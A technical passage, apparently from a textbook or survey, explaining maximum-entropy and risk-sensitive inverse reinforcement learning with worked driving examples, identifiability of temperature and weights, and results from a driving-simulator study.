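If the expert is assumed to minimise cost exactly, no set of weights can explain a driver who usually leaves a wide gap but sometimes takes a smaller one. The methods in the previous section penalise such lapses or allow a fixed amount of excess cost. Another approach is to model the lapses by treating the expert as a softmin agent, which makes low-cost errors often and high-cost errors rarely. The observer can then look for the weights that make the whole record, including the errors, most probable.

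### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Abbeel and Ng's learner matches the expert's feature expectations, but many different policies can do that. Suppose three gaps in traffic have closeness 0, 0.5 and 1, and the driver's average is 0.5. Always taking the middle gap gives this average, and so does tossing a coin between the other two. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P ln P, among all those that match the expert. Entropy is larger when the probability is spread more evenly, so in this example each gap gets a probability of one third.

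For the general solution, let P(τ) be the probability of an option or trajectory τ, φ(τ) its feature totals, and φ̂ the expert's average totals. The probabilities must sum to one and satisfy Σ P(τ)φ(τ) = φ̂. With a multiplier θᵢ for each feature and ν for the sum, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

−ln P(τ) − 1 − θ·φ(τ) − ν = 0,

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(−θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(−θ·φ(τ′)).

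This is the softmin formula with θ = βc, so each multiplier is the inverse temperature times a feature weight.

The observer still has to find θ. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = −θ·φ̂ − ln Z(θ),

and its gradient is

∇L(θ) = φ(model) − φ̂,

where φ(model) is the average of φ(τ) under the model. If the model drives closer to other cars than the expert does, raising the weight on closeness makes the demonstrations more probable. At the maximum the two averages agree, so maximum likelihood also matches the expert's feature expectations. L is concave, which means that a search cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

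### A step that stays on the simplex

An ordinary gradient step adds a number to each weight, which can make a weight negative or change the sum. Entropic mirror descent multiplies the weights instead. Let g be the gradient with respect to c of the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood, so that g = β(φ̂ − φ(model)). Each step minimises

g·c + (1/η) Σᵢ cᵢ ln(cᵢ/cᵢ,old)

over the simplex. The first term lowers the loss, and the second penalises moving far from the old weights. A larger step size η allows a bigger move. The solution is

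cᵢ,new = cᵢ,old exp(−ηgᵢ) / Σⱼ cⱼ,old exp(−ηgⱼ).

In the running example, options A, B and C have closeness 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 and slowness 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. A softmin driver with β = 10 and weights of 0.75 on closeness and 0.25 on slowness chooses C with probability 0.76, B with probability 0.22 and A with probability 0.02. An observer who knows β and has a long record of these choices starts from equal weights, with η = 0.1.

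| Quantity | Closeness | Slowness |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's average | 0.181 | 0.697 |
| Model's average at equal weights | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| Gradient of the loss (10 × the difference) | −2.46 | 2.69 |
| Factor exp(−0.1 × gradient) | 1.28 | 0.76 |
| New weight after rescaling | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The next two steps raise the closeness weight to 0.67 and 0.70, and it settles at 0.75. Syed and Schapire used the same kind of multiplication in their game, but to find the worst weights for the learner. The starting weights must all be positive, because a weight of zero would stay at zero however many times it was multiplied.

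### What the errors reveal

An exact minimiser would take C every time, which is consistent with any closeness weight w from 4/7 to 1. The softmin driver's occasional choices of A and B are enough to find the exact value. The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities, called the log-odds, equals β times the difference in cost:

ln(P(C)/P(B)) = β(0.7w − 0.4) = 1.25,

ln(P(C)/P(A)) = β(1.4w − 0.7) = 3.5.

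Dividing the second equation by the first removes β and leaves an equation that only w = 0.75 satisfies. Either equation then gives β = 10.

If B and C were the only options, the observer would have just the first equation. It holds for w = 0.75 and β = 10, but also for an erratic driver who ignores slowness (w = 1, β = 4.2) and a very consistent driver who gives the two features similar weight (w = 0.6, β = 62.5).

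Even with the full menu, the observer has some difficulty separating w from β, because the driver takes A only about once in 44 choices. Estimating w with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 34 choices if the observer knows β, but about 1,070 if the observer has to estimate β as well.

A different problem arises if the driver makes no errors and takes C every time. For any w above 4/7, the likelihood then keeps rising as β grows, so it has no maximum at a finite β. An observer who fixes β at 10 can estimate w, but the estimate is 1, which would mean the driver doesn't care about slowness at all.

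All of this assumes that the driver's errors follow the softmin pattern. Suppose instead that he takes C whenever he is paying attention, but is distracted 6% of the time and then picks an option at random, so he takes A and B 2% of the time each. The softmin model can reproduce these frequencies exactly, but only with negative weights. At β = 1, these are about −17 on closeness and −22 on slowness, which would mean that the driver enjoys tailgating. Because the fit is perfect, checking it would not reveal that the model of the errors is wrong.

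### Only the product of β and the weights is identified

The likelihood depends on β and c only through their product θ, so doubling β and halving every weight leaves it unchanged. The observer can infer from the driver's choices that θ is 7.5 for closeness and 2.5 for slowness. Dividing these values by their sum gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the sum, 10, is β. Requiring the weights to sum to one is therefore harmless if the signs are right and the observer leaves β free.

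It is a real restriction if the observer also fixes β. With β = 5, the first log-odds equation gives w = 0.93 and the second gives w = 1. The maximum likelihood estimate is about 0.96, so the observer concludes that closeness matters more than 20 times as much as slowness, when the true ratio is 3. If the observer fixes β at 20, the estimate of w is too low, between 0.63 and 0.66.

The mistake is hard to spot from the choices. With β = 5 and w = 0.96, the model predicts that the driver takes C 77% of the time, B 20% and A 3%. The true frequencies are 76%, 22% and 2%. Using a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level, the observer would need about 900 choices to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

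A limit on the size of the weights can have a similar effect. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2015) shrinks all the weights in proportion whenever the largest exceeds a chosen bound. The model has no separate β, so the bound also limits how consistently it can behave. If the expert is more consistent than the bound allows, the fitted weights can't reproduce the expert's choices.

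### The same problem in economics

Economists who study discrete choice divide an option's utility into a systematic part, often a weighted sum of features, and a random part that the analyst can't see. The analyst has to fix the level and scale of utility.

Khakieconomics' *A simple model of choice* (2019) gives an example with two options whose systematic utilities are 3 and 1 and whose random parts are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The person picks the first option 92% of the time, and raising the utilities to 53 and 51 doesn't change this. Because choices don't reveal the level of utility, analysts fix the utility of one option, as with the anchor described earlier. The manual of Stata, a statistics package, applies the same rule to intercepts (a separate constant for each option), so a model with A options estimates only A − 1 of them.

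In the same example, doubling the standard deviation of the random parts lowers the first option's share to 76%, but doubling the gap in systematic utility as well restores it to 92%. Choices therefore can't separate strong preferences from small random influences. In the logit model, the economists' version of softmin, the random parts follow a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β. Analysts usually set that scale to 1, which fixes β at 1 and leaves the weights free to take any size.

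| Convention | Closeness | Slowness | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to one | 0.75 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Logit scale of 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Closeness weight fixed at 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 7.5 |

All three rows predict the same choices. Each convention fixes one number, and applying two conventions at once causes problems for an observer.

The logit convention also makes it risky to compare people's weights. A second driver with the same preferences but twice as much randomness would have logit weights of 3.75 and 1.25, and a reader might wrongly conclude that this driver cares half as much about everything. The ratio of the two weights is 3 for both drivers. Transport economists often report such a ratio, the value of time, which is the weight on travel time divided by the weight on money. Tran and colleagues list correct scale normalisation as one of the conditions for interpreting the value of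 time.

### Demonstrations that unfold over time

In a sequential problem, Z(θ) sums over every possible trajectory. With four actions and ten steps, there are more than a million action sequences. But computing the gradient requires only the model's average feature totals, which Audiffren and colleagues, following Ziebart and colleagues, get by multiplying each state's features by the expected number of visits to it. A backward pass computes the model's policy from the last step to the first. A forward pass then follows that policy from the starting state and adds up the expected visits. For 100 states and ten steps, this takes a table of 1,000 entries.

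When transitions are random, the 2008 method multiplies exp(−cost) for each trajectory by the probability of its transitions, which makes the agent too optimistic. In the earlier example of the driver behind the lorry, staying costs 6 and overtaking costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. At β = 1, the trajectory formula gives staying a weight of e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025 and overtaking a weight of (e⁰ + e⁻¹⁰)/2 ≈ 0.5, so the driver overtakes 99.5% of the time. A softmin agent that compares the expected costs of 6 and 5 would overtake only 73% of the time.

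A lucky, low-cost outcome dominates the average of exp(−cost), so the formula in effect describes a risk-seeking agent, with entropic risk and a negative risk parameter. In 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey replaced it with maximum causal entropy, in which an action can depend on what has already happened but not on the outcomes of later transitions. This leads to the sequential softmin agent described earlier, whose soft value averages over the next state.

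Rawat and Rust compare economists' two main ways of fitting that agent. The nested fixed point algorithm searches over weights in an outer loop and solves the soft Bellman equation again for each trial set of weights. The number of operations in each step of the inner solution can grow with the cube of the number of states.

Hotz and Miller's 1993 method avoids the inner loop. The analyst first estimates the expert's policy from the data, for example by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state. From this policy the analyst computes the discounted feature totals that follow each action, together with a correction for the randomness of later choices. If the cost is a weighted sum of k features, the analyst has to solve k + 1 systems of linear equations, but only once. Every state then becomes a menu like A, B and C, with discounted totals in place of the features, and the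 analyst fits an ordinary logit model. However, errors in the counts carry over into the weights. In 2002 Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed using the fitted weights to update the policy and repeating the procedure. If the repetitions converge, the estimate is as precise as that of the nested algorithm.

### Curvature and error rates

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how quickly the estimated weights approach the right ones. Their loss compares the expert's average cost with the best that any policy could achieve, counting the softmin agent's bonus for randomness:

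loss(c) = c·φ̂ − min over policies of [expected cost − (1/β) × entropy].

Its gradient is again φ̂ − φ(model), and the loss is convex. For deterministic transitions, it equals the negative log-likelihood divided by β.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For a single menu, the Hessian is β times the covariance matrix of the features under the model. The loss is flat in any direction v for which v·φ is the same for every option. If only B and C are on the menu, v = (4, 3) is such a direction, because v·φ is 2.8 for both. Adding any multiple of (4, 3) to the weights shifts both costs equally, so it doesn't change the choices.

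Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the same test works for sequences. Two sets of weights produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when their difference lies in the Hessian's null space, the set of directions without curvature. Moving the weights in these directions changes the cost only by potential shaping, apart from changes in situations that never occur. The null space is the same at every set of weights, and the Hessian doesn't depend on the demonstrations. An engineer who knows the transition probabilities and β can therefore compute the Hessian at any trial weights and check whether a list of features is adequate before recording any demonstrations.

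If the null space contains only zero, the squared error of the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. The excess loss, which is the loss at the estimated weights minus the loss at the best weights, falls at the same rate. Earlier guarantees for the excess loss gave only 1/√n. Making the excess loss ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many demonstrations under the new bound and a hundred times as many under the old ones. The result doesn't require the expert to visit every state. It also holds when no weights explain the expert perfectly, and the error is then measured from the best-fitting weights.

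The paper weights the squared error by the Hessian, so errors in directions where the loss is nearly flat add little to it. In the running example, with β fixed at 10 and no restriction on the sum of the weights, the flattest direction is the one that raises both weights together. The loss curves about 190 times as sharply in the steepest direction, so the same weighted error allows an error about 14 times as large in the flattest direction as in the steepest. A fast rate for the weighted error therefore does not guarantee accurate weights from a modest number of demonstrations.

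A matching lower bound shows that no other method can do much better when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct. For any method and any large enough n, there are true weights for which the weighted squared error is at least a constant times k/(βn) with probability at least 1/2, where k is the number of features. This holds even if the observer already knows the weights to within an arbitrarily small neighbourhood.

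When transitions are random, the loss and the likelihood differ. The loss uses the expert's average feature totals, which partly reflect luck in where the transitions led. The likelihood depends on the probability of each action given the state in which the expert took it, so this luck adds less noise, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect maximum likelihood to reach the best possible accuracy. However, maximizing the likelihood is no longer a convex problem. In their two-step example with a single demonstration, two sets of weights have negative log-likelihoods of 1.29 and 1.48, but the set halfway between them has 1.64. Because of rises like this, a search that only moves downhill can get stuck before it reaches the best weights. It is not known whether any algorithm can be both as accurate as possible and fast enough to run, even for small problems with a finite number of states.

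### A distribution over weights

Maximum likelihood returns one set of weights and, on its own, gives no indication of how many others fit almost as well. Bayesian estimation, which Ramachandran and Amir brought to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007, returns a probability distribution over weights. The observer starts with a prior distribution, multiplies it by the likelihood of the demonstrations and rescales the result to sum to one:

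P(c | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | c) × P(c).

Suppose the observer knows that β is 10, initially considers every w from 0 to 1 equally likely, and sees eight choices of C and two of B. The most probable value of w is 0.8, but 90% of the probability lies between 0.66 and 0.96. After 100 choices in the driver's typical proportions, the 90% range shrinks to about 0.70–0.80. If β is unknown, the observer needs a prior for it too, and after only ten choices the estimate of w depends heavily on that prior.

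The distribution also shows which features are redundant. If the list includes both speed and slowness, different weights can predict the same behaviour. Those weights have equal likelihood, so their relative probabilities depend only on the prior, however many demonstrations the observer collects. A narrow distribution is therefore evidence about the expert only if the prior was much wider.

With more than a few features, the observer can't calculate the distribution at every point and instead draws samples using Markov chain Monte Carlo. The basic algorithm proposes a small random change to the weights. It always accepts the change if the new weights are more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new weights' probability to the old weights' probability. Over many rounds, the time the algorithm spends near each set of weights becomes proportional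 to that set's probability.

Every proposal requires solving the forward problem again, which takes a lot of computation. Rawat and Rust describe two methods from 2009, one by Imai and colleagues and one by Norets, that gradually improve the forward solution as the sampling goes on. These methods can also sample the influences that the analyst can't see, so the analyst no longer has to assume that these influences follow a Gumbel distribution and are independent from one step to the next.

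### Learning from few comparison trajectories

A robot arm moves continuously, so there is no list of trajectories over which to compute Z. Researchers usually approximate Z with a sample. If C* is the cost of the demonstration and Cᵢ the cost of each sampled trajectory, the demonstration has probability

exp(−C*) / [exp(−C*) + Σᵢ exp(−Cᵢ)].

A poor sample of trajectories gives misleading weights, because some trajectory outside it may have a lower cost than the demonstration. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) therefore generates the comparison trajectories with an optimal-control solver, a program that computes the lowest-cost movement for given weights.

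Their method starts with small positive weights and the solver's trajectory for them. It finds the change in weights that most increases the demonstration's probability, keeping every weight non-negative. The solver then computes a new trajectory for the changed weights. The method accepts the change if the new trajectory is closer to the demonstration than the last one, in either features or cost. Otherwise it divides the step by four and tries again, up to ten times. Early trajectories tend to be bad in ways that help correct the weights. For example, the arm may go straight through an obstacle, and the next update then raises the weight on avoiding obstacles.

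A trajectory's influence on the update decreases exponentially as its cost increases, so the method can discard old trajectories. In the tests, each update used only the most recent trajectory.

Mehrdad and colleagues compared it with two earlier methods, PI²-IRL and IS-IRL, which start from 20 random variations on the demonstration. In three tasks, a point had to reach a target while avoiding one, four or five obstacles. In the fourth, a simulated arm with seven joints had to reach around four boxes, and the cost function had 37 features. The table gives the true cost of the trajectory that each method's weights produce, divided by the true cost of the lowest-cost trajectory the solver found with the true weights. An asterisk marks a trajectory that did not reach the target.

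| Task | New method | IS-IRL | PI²-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, one obstacle | 1.01 | 1.02 | 3.6 |
| Point, four obstacles | 1.19 | 11.8* | 12.5* |
| Point, five obstacles | 1.13 | 1.16 | 12.3* |
| Arm | 1.14 | 1.18 | 42.4* |
| Arm, obstacles and target moved | 2.00 | 2.16 | 2.08* |

For the arm, the new method generated 14 trajectories in total and took 22 seconds. IS-IRL used 55 and took 51 seconds, and PI²-IRL used 20 and took 100 seconds. On the point tasks, PI²-IRL was the fastest but had the worst results.

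Mehrdad and colleagues report that IS-IRL tends to raise its weights far more than necessary. This happens because, once the demonstration has a lower cost than every comparison, scaling up all the weights always makes the demonstration more probable. In the arm tests, they kept every weight between 0 and 1 for all three methods. Without this limit, IS-IRL put so much weight on avoiding obstacles that the arm did not move.

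The title's "minimal observations" refers to the comparison trajectories. Each task had a single demonstration, which the solver computed from a weighted sum of the same features, so the expert made no errors. The tests therefore don't show how well the method works when a human demonstrator makes errors. They also measure the cost of the resulting movements, not how close the learned weights are to the true ones.

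Even the cost can be a misleading measure of how good a movement is. The researchers had tuned the true weights for the original obstacle layout, and when the obstacles moved, these weights led the arm into one of them. The movement produced by the learned weights had twice the cost but avoided the collision.

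## Can the weights be learned if the expert's attitude to risk is also unknown?

A driver following an erratic car leaves a wide gap. The driver may care more than most people about avoiding collisions, or may care only as much as anyone else but plan as if the car ahead were likely to brake. An observer who assumes that the driver minimises expected cost has to attribute the whole gap to the feature weights. Singh and colleagues try to infer the weights and the attitude to risk together. They assume only that the attitude is a coherent risk measure, so shifting or rescaling the cost doesn't change the expert's choice.

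### The risk envelope

The method rests on a representation theorem by Artzner and colleagues. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, a rule ρ is coherent if and only if there is a closed, convex set P of probability distributions such that, for every uncertain cost Z,

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of E_q[Z].

The agent behaves as if an opponent picked the least favourable distribution from P, the set that Singh and colleagues call the risk envelope. In the earlier lorry example, staying behind costs 6, and overtaking costs 10 if the road ahead is blocked and 0 if it is clear. If P contains only the true distribution, in which both outcomes are equally likely, overtaking has an expected cost of 5 and the driver overtakes. If P lets the chance of a blocked road range from 0.4 to 0.7, the highest expected cost of overtaking is 7 and the driver stays behind. If P contains every distribution,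 the driver considers only the worst outcome. For conditional value-at-risk at level α, the envelope contains the distributions in which no outcome's probability exceeds 1/α times its true value. At α = 0.8, the chance of a blocked road can rise to 0.625, which gives overtaking an expected cost of 6.25.

An envelope can also represent doubt about the probabilities. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with Ellsberg's paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins $10, and also when black does. No single probability of red in the second urn explains both preferences, since it would have to be both below and above one half. An envelope in which that probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 explains them, because the lowest expected winnings from the second urn are then $4 for either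 colour, compared with $5 from the first.

### What one action reveals when the cost is known

Suppose a driver chooses a gap of u car lengths behind a leader who may brake. The feature "danger" is (4 − u)² if the leader brakes and 0 otherwise, and the feature "lag" is u² in both cases. The observer knows that the cost is 2 × danger + lag, and sees the driver choose a gap of 2. The cost of this gap is 12 if the leader brakes and 4 if not.

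If the gap is optimal, no small change to it lowers the expected cost under the worst distribution in the envelope. With a probability q of braking, the expected cost is 2q(4 − u)² + u². Its derivative at u = 2 is 4 − 8q, which is zero only at q = 0.5. The gap then has an expected cost of 8. No distribution in the envelope can give the chosen gap a higher expected cost than this, so

12q + 4(1 − q) ≤ 8,

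which means that q is at most 0.5.

With more outcomes, several distributions may satisfy the optimality conditions. A linear programme finds the one that gives the observed action the highest expected cost, τ′. The true worst distribution (or a mixture, if several are equally bad) also satisfies the conditions, so the expert's own worst-case cost can't exceed τ′. Let g list the cost of the observed action under each outcome. Every distribution in the envelope then satisfies

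g·q ≤ τ′,

and the distributions that satisfy this inequality form a halfspace. For three outcomes, the possible distributions form a triangle, and each observed action may cut a piece off it. The algorithm never cuts into the true envelope, so what remains makes the expert look at least as cautious as they are.

If the leader really brakes a quarter of the time, a driver who minimised this expected cost would leave a gap of only 1.33. The actual driver behaves as if the leader braked half the time. The observer can't tell whether the driver believes the leader brakes that often or knows the true rate and is being cautious.

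The lower end of the envelope also remains unknown. An envelope from 0.1 to 0.5 gives the same gap as one containing only 0.5, because braking is always the worse outcome here. Singh and colleagues' convergence theorem is therefore about predictions. If the cost is strictly convex in the action, and infinitely many optimal demonstrations come arbitrarily close to every state in a region, then the remaining set predicts the expert's action correctly throughout that region.

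They tested the method on a simulated linear system with ten state variables, five controls and three possible disturbances. About 20 demonstrations brought the estimated envelope close to the true one, and the prediction error had already dropped sharply after ten. But many demonstrations repeat what the observer already knows, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose disturbances likely to reveal new parts of the envelope's boundary. In their experiments, this made convergence faster and less variable.

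### Learning the probabilities and weights together

If the weights are unknown too, the expected cost under a distribution v is

Σⱼ Σₕ v(j) c(h) φₕ(j),

where φₕ(j) is the value of feature h in outcome j. The unknown probabilities and weights appear only as products, so the programme is no longer linear. Singh and colleagues replace each product v(j)c(h) with a new variable z(j,h). They require these variables to lie between 0 and 1 and to sum to one, which makes the programme linear again. Each observed action now gives a halfspace of possible tables z.

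Suppose the true probabilities are v = (0.3, 0.7) and the true weights are c = (0.2, 0.8). The products are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Outcome 2 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

As noted earlier, the row totals return the probabilities and the column totals return the weights, because both sets sum to one.

In a table of products, the rows are multiples of each other. Here the bottom row is 7/3 times the top one. Such a table has rank one, but the linear programme doesn't enforce this, so it would also allow a table with 0.20 and 0.10 in the top row and 0 and 0.70 in the bottom row. The totals are the same, so the observer would recover the same v and c, but this table describes an agent whose weights depend on the outcome. Such an agent would ignore feature 1 in outcome 2.

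Requiring rank one would make the problem non-convex. A table with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere is a table of products, and so is one with a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. Their average has 0.5 in each of those corners and is not a table of products.

The tables that remain after all the demonstrations form a region with flat sides. Each corner of this region gives an estimate of the weights and one distribution for the envelope. The expert has only one set of weights, so widely scattered estimates suggest a problem. Singh and colleagues recommend checking that the estimates cluster tightly and that the table at each corner is close to rank one.

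An observer who only wants to predict the expert doesn't need to separate the weights from the attitude to risk, and can instead compute the action that is best against the worst remaining table. Separating them makes that computation smaller. It also helps when only one of them carries over to a new setting, for example when a driver is as cautious as before but has a different task.

Singh and colleagues ran the synthetic test with unknown weights on the same kind of system, with ten state variables and three randomly generated quadratic features. After 200 demonstrations, the weight estimates clustered near the true values. The test was favourable because the expert was exactly optimal and the observer knew the right features. The randomly generated dynamics probably also made every feature vary under every disturbance, which doesn't always happen on real roads.

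### When caution looks like a preference

Return to the driver who leaves a gap of 2, but suppose the observer no longer knows the weights. Let w be the weight on danger, 1 − w the weight on lag and v the probability of braking that the driver plans for. The expected cost is

vw(4 − u)² + (1 − w)u².

The best gap depends only on the ratio vw/(1 − w), and it is 2 whenever that ratio is 1. Three quite different drivers have a ratio of 1 when the leader brakes a quarter of the time.

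| Driver | w | v | Gap now | Gap if the leader brakes 5% of the time | Gap if the leader is certain to brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true probability | 0.8 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.67 | 3.2 |
| Doubles the probability | 0.67 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Assumes the worst | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The driver who doubles the probability treats any chance above one half as certain. More demonstrations behind the same leader would not distinguish these drivers. Demonstrations behind a calmer leader would identify the one who assumes the worst, but the other two would still choose the same gap as each other.

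This happens because danger matters under only one disturbance, braking. The product for danger and no braking is always multiplied by zero, so the data don't directly limit it, but the observer needs it to calculate the sum that gives the weight on danger. Collisions often have this structure because the feature that records them stays at zero unless something goes wrong.

All three drivers choose different gaps once the leader is certain to brake, because their attitudes to risk no longer affect the choice. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for agents who apply a utility function to their total reward. If the transitions are deterministic, the utility function does not affect which policies are optimal. An observer could therefore learn the weights from situations with certain outcomes and then learn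 the attitude to risk from uncertain ones, provided the weights are the same in both.

### Looking several manoeuvres ahead

The linear programme becomes intractable when the driver plans over several manoeuvres. If the leader accelerates, the observer sees how the driver reacts, but not what the driver would have done if the leader had braked. Those unseen plans influenced the driver's earlier choice, and they depend on plans for later manoeuvres.

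Singh and colleagues therefore switch to maximum likelihood. They fix the directions of the envelope's flat sides in advance and learn how far to move each side inwards. For four manoeuvres they use eight sides, which set an upper and a lower limit on each manoeuvre's probability. They model the driver as a softmin agent, who is more likely to choose control sequences with a lower risk-adjusted cost. This cost is calculated backwards, applying the envelope at each future manoeuvre. They then search for the eight offsets and the feature weights that make the demonstrations most probable, using mirror descent to keep the weights on the simplex. This method handles a much wider range of problems, but the estimated envelope may no longer contain the true one. The likelihood is also neither convex nor smooth, so the search may settle on a local optimum.

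The search doesn't adjust the inverse temperature β, and the paper doesn't report its value. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that other methods either fix β or estimate it jointly with the weights. When the weights are restricted to the simplex, a fixed β limits how consistent a risk-neutral driver can be. A risk-sensitive model can partly avoid that limit by assigning more probability to high-cost outcomes.

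If the weights are 2/3 on danger and 1/3 on lag, β = 1, and the driver can choose only a gap of 0 or 2, a model that uses a braking probability of 0.25 gives odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of the larger gap. With a probability of 0.5, the odds are about 14 to 1. A risk-sensitive model may therefore predict better partly because it can represent less random behaviour, even if it is wrong about the driver's attitude to risk.

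### The driving study

Singh and colleagues tested the likelihood method on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The participants had to follow a lead car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car did nothing, accelerated or decelerated, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. They practised for about a minute, then drove for one minute to provide training data and another to provide test data. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) had earlier used a simpler driving game, also with ten participants, and a model that looked only one manoeuvre ahead.

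The cost in the new study had six features:

- being less than 2.5 metres behind the leader, or ahead of it;
- being more than 2.5 metres behind;
- the difference in forward speed;
- abrupt changes in acceleration;
- the sideways distance from the leader;
- crossing the edge of the road.

The model planned two manoeuvres ahead, or three seconds. It chose from 15 control sequences for the first manoeuvre and five for the second. These sequences came from clustering each participant's own training data. The comparison model used the same horizon but minimised expected cost under the true probabilities.

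The researchers compared the models' prediction errors on 51 test segments of 1.5 seconds for each participant. The risk-sensitive model reduced the average error in following distance for all ten participants, by between 2.6% and 22.0%. For relative forward speed, the change ranged from a 0.3% increase in error to a 23.1% reduction.

| Participant | Reduction in distance error | Reduction in speed error |
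|---|---|---|
| 2 (inferred to be highly risk-averse) | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 5 (inferred to be averse to ambiguity) | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| 4 (inferred to be risk-neutral) | 2.6% | −0.3% |
| Average of all ten | 10.6% | 11.4% |

For participant 3, the risk-sensitive model did worse on sideways position and speed, by 2.7% and 3.0%. The paper considers the two models comparable on sideways movement. The errors there were only 0.19 to 0.42 metres, and most of the risk came from the leader speeding up or slowing down.

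Participant 2 stayed about six car lengths behind the leader on average. The inferred envelope gave deceleration a probability of roughly 0.5 to 0.85, although the true probability was 0.3. At one point, when the cars were less than four lengths apart, the risk-sensitive model gave braking a probability of about 0.89, and the participant did brake. The risk-neutral model spread its predictions widely and gave more probability to movements that would have closed the gap further.

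The risk-neutral model did better on four occasions, all with the cars about five or six lengths apart. On two of these, the risk-sensitive model predicted braking well before the participant braked. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to slight overfitting of the envelope, which more training data might correct. This is plausible, since a minute contains only about 40 manoeuvres.

The envelope for participant 5 is harder to interpret. It gave deceleration a very low probability and acceleration a wide range, yet this participant often braked in advance to keep a safe distance. Someone who hardly expected the leader to slow down would have little reason to brake early. The model predicted the braking better than the competing model, but the envelope may have compensated for something missing from the cost.

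### Weights from two models of the same driver

Singh and colleagues also compare the weights that the two models learned for participants 2 and 5. They list the four features that most affect movement along the road:

| Feature | Participant 2, risk-sensitive | Participant 2, risk-neutral | Participant 5, risk-sensitive | Participant 5, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too close or ahead | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
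| Large following distance | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Relative speed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Abrupt acceleration | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For participant 2, most of the weights are nearly the same in both models, but the predictions differ considerably. A robot using these weights would also need the envelope, because the weights alone don't determine how large a gap the robot should leave. The risk-sensitive model puts about twice as much weight on being too close, so the paper slightly overstates the similarity when it calls the two sets of weights extremely similar.

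With the features scaled as in the study, the risk-sensitive model for participant 5 gives a large following distance more than three times the weight of relative speed, while the risk-neutral model gives relative speed the larger weight. A reader who saw only the risk-neutral weights would conclude that this participant didn't much mind falling behind, but the risk-sensitive weights suggest that falling behind was by far the participant's main concern.

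Better predictions are some evidence for the risk-sensitive weights, but the participants' true weights are unknown. Singh and colleagues conclude that changing the weights alone cannot account for the more complicated ways in which people respond to uncertainty. The study supports this for its six features, but it compares weights for only two people and uses only one baseline. A second baseline that minimised expected cost under a single learned distribution would have allowed for participants who misjudged how often the leader braked, and so shown whether the predictions need a whole envelope. Estimating β separately for each model would have shown how much of the improvement came from less random predictions.

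### Later work on joint inference

Researchers have also tried models with fewer free parameters. Ratliff and Mazumdar's *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recovers the parameters of an agent's risk preferences with a gradient-based method, and tests this on a grid world and a model of ride-sharing passengers. Singh and colleagues object that the observer must choose the form of the risk measure and the utility function in advance, which is difficult in most applications.

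A coherent risk measure can't represent an attitude to risk that depends on how much someone has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli describe a choice between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already earned €1,000, but to take the €50 if they have earned nothing. Singh and colleagues' model can't represent this because money already earned adds the same constant to both options and, under translation invariance, that constant doesn't affect the choice. A utility function of the total reward can represent it.

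Lazzati and Metelli describe learning the reward and the utility function together as the most interesting and challenging version of the problem, but their algorithms learn only the utility and need the reward to be known. Even then, many utility functions fit the same behaviour, and some give wrong predictions when the transition probabilities or the reward change. Demonstrations from several environments reduce this ambiguity.

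Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the opposite choice and learn the reward under a fixed attitude to risk. In their model, the reward for a given state and action is random, as when a robot handles a fragile object and the contact varies. Matching average rewards can't distinguish two such rewards with the same mean but different spreads, so their method compares whole distributions. It searches for rewards under which every quantile of the expert's total is at least as high as the learner's. By default, the learner maximises the average of its worst 5% of totals (conditional value-at-risk at a level of 0.05). The researchers choose this measure before each run, so the method doesn't estimate how cautious the expert is.

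A paper from 2026 does estimate both parts. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, learn from pairwise comparisons between the actions of a robot moving among pedestrians. Their model of the person is cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses extra weight and distort probabilities. The distorted probability is

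w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ).

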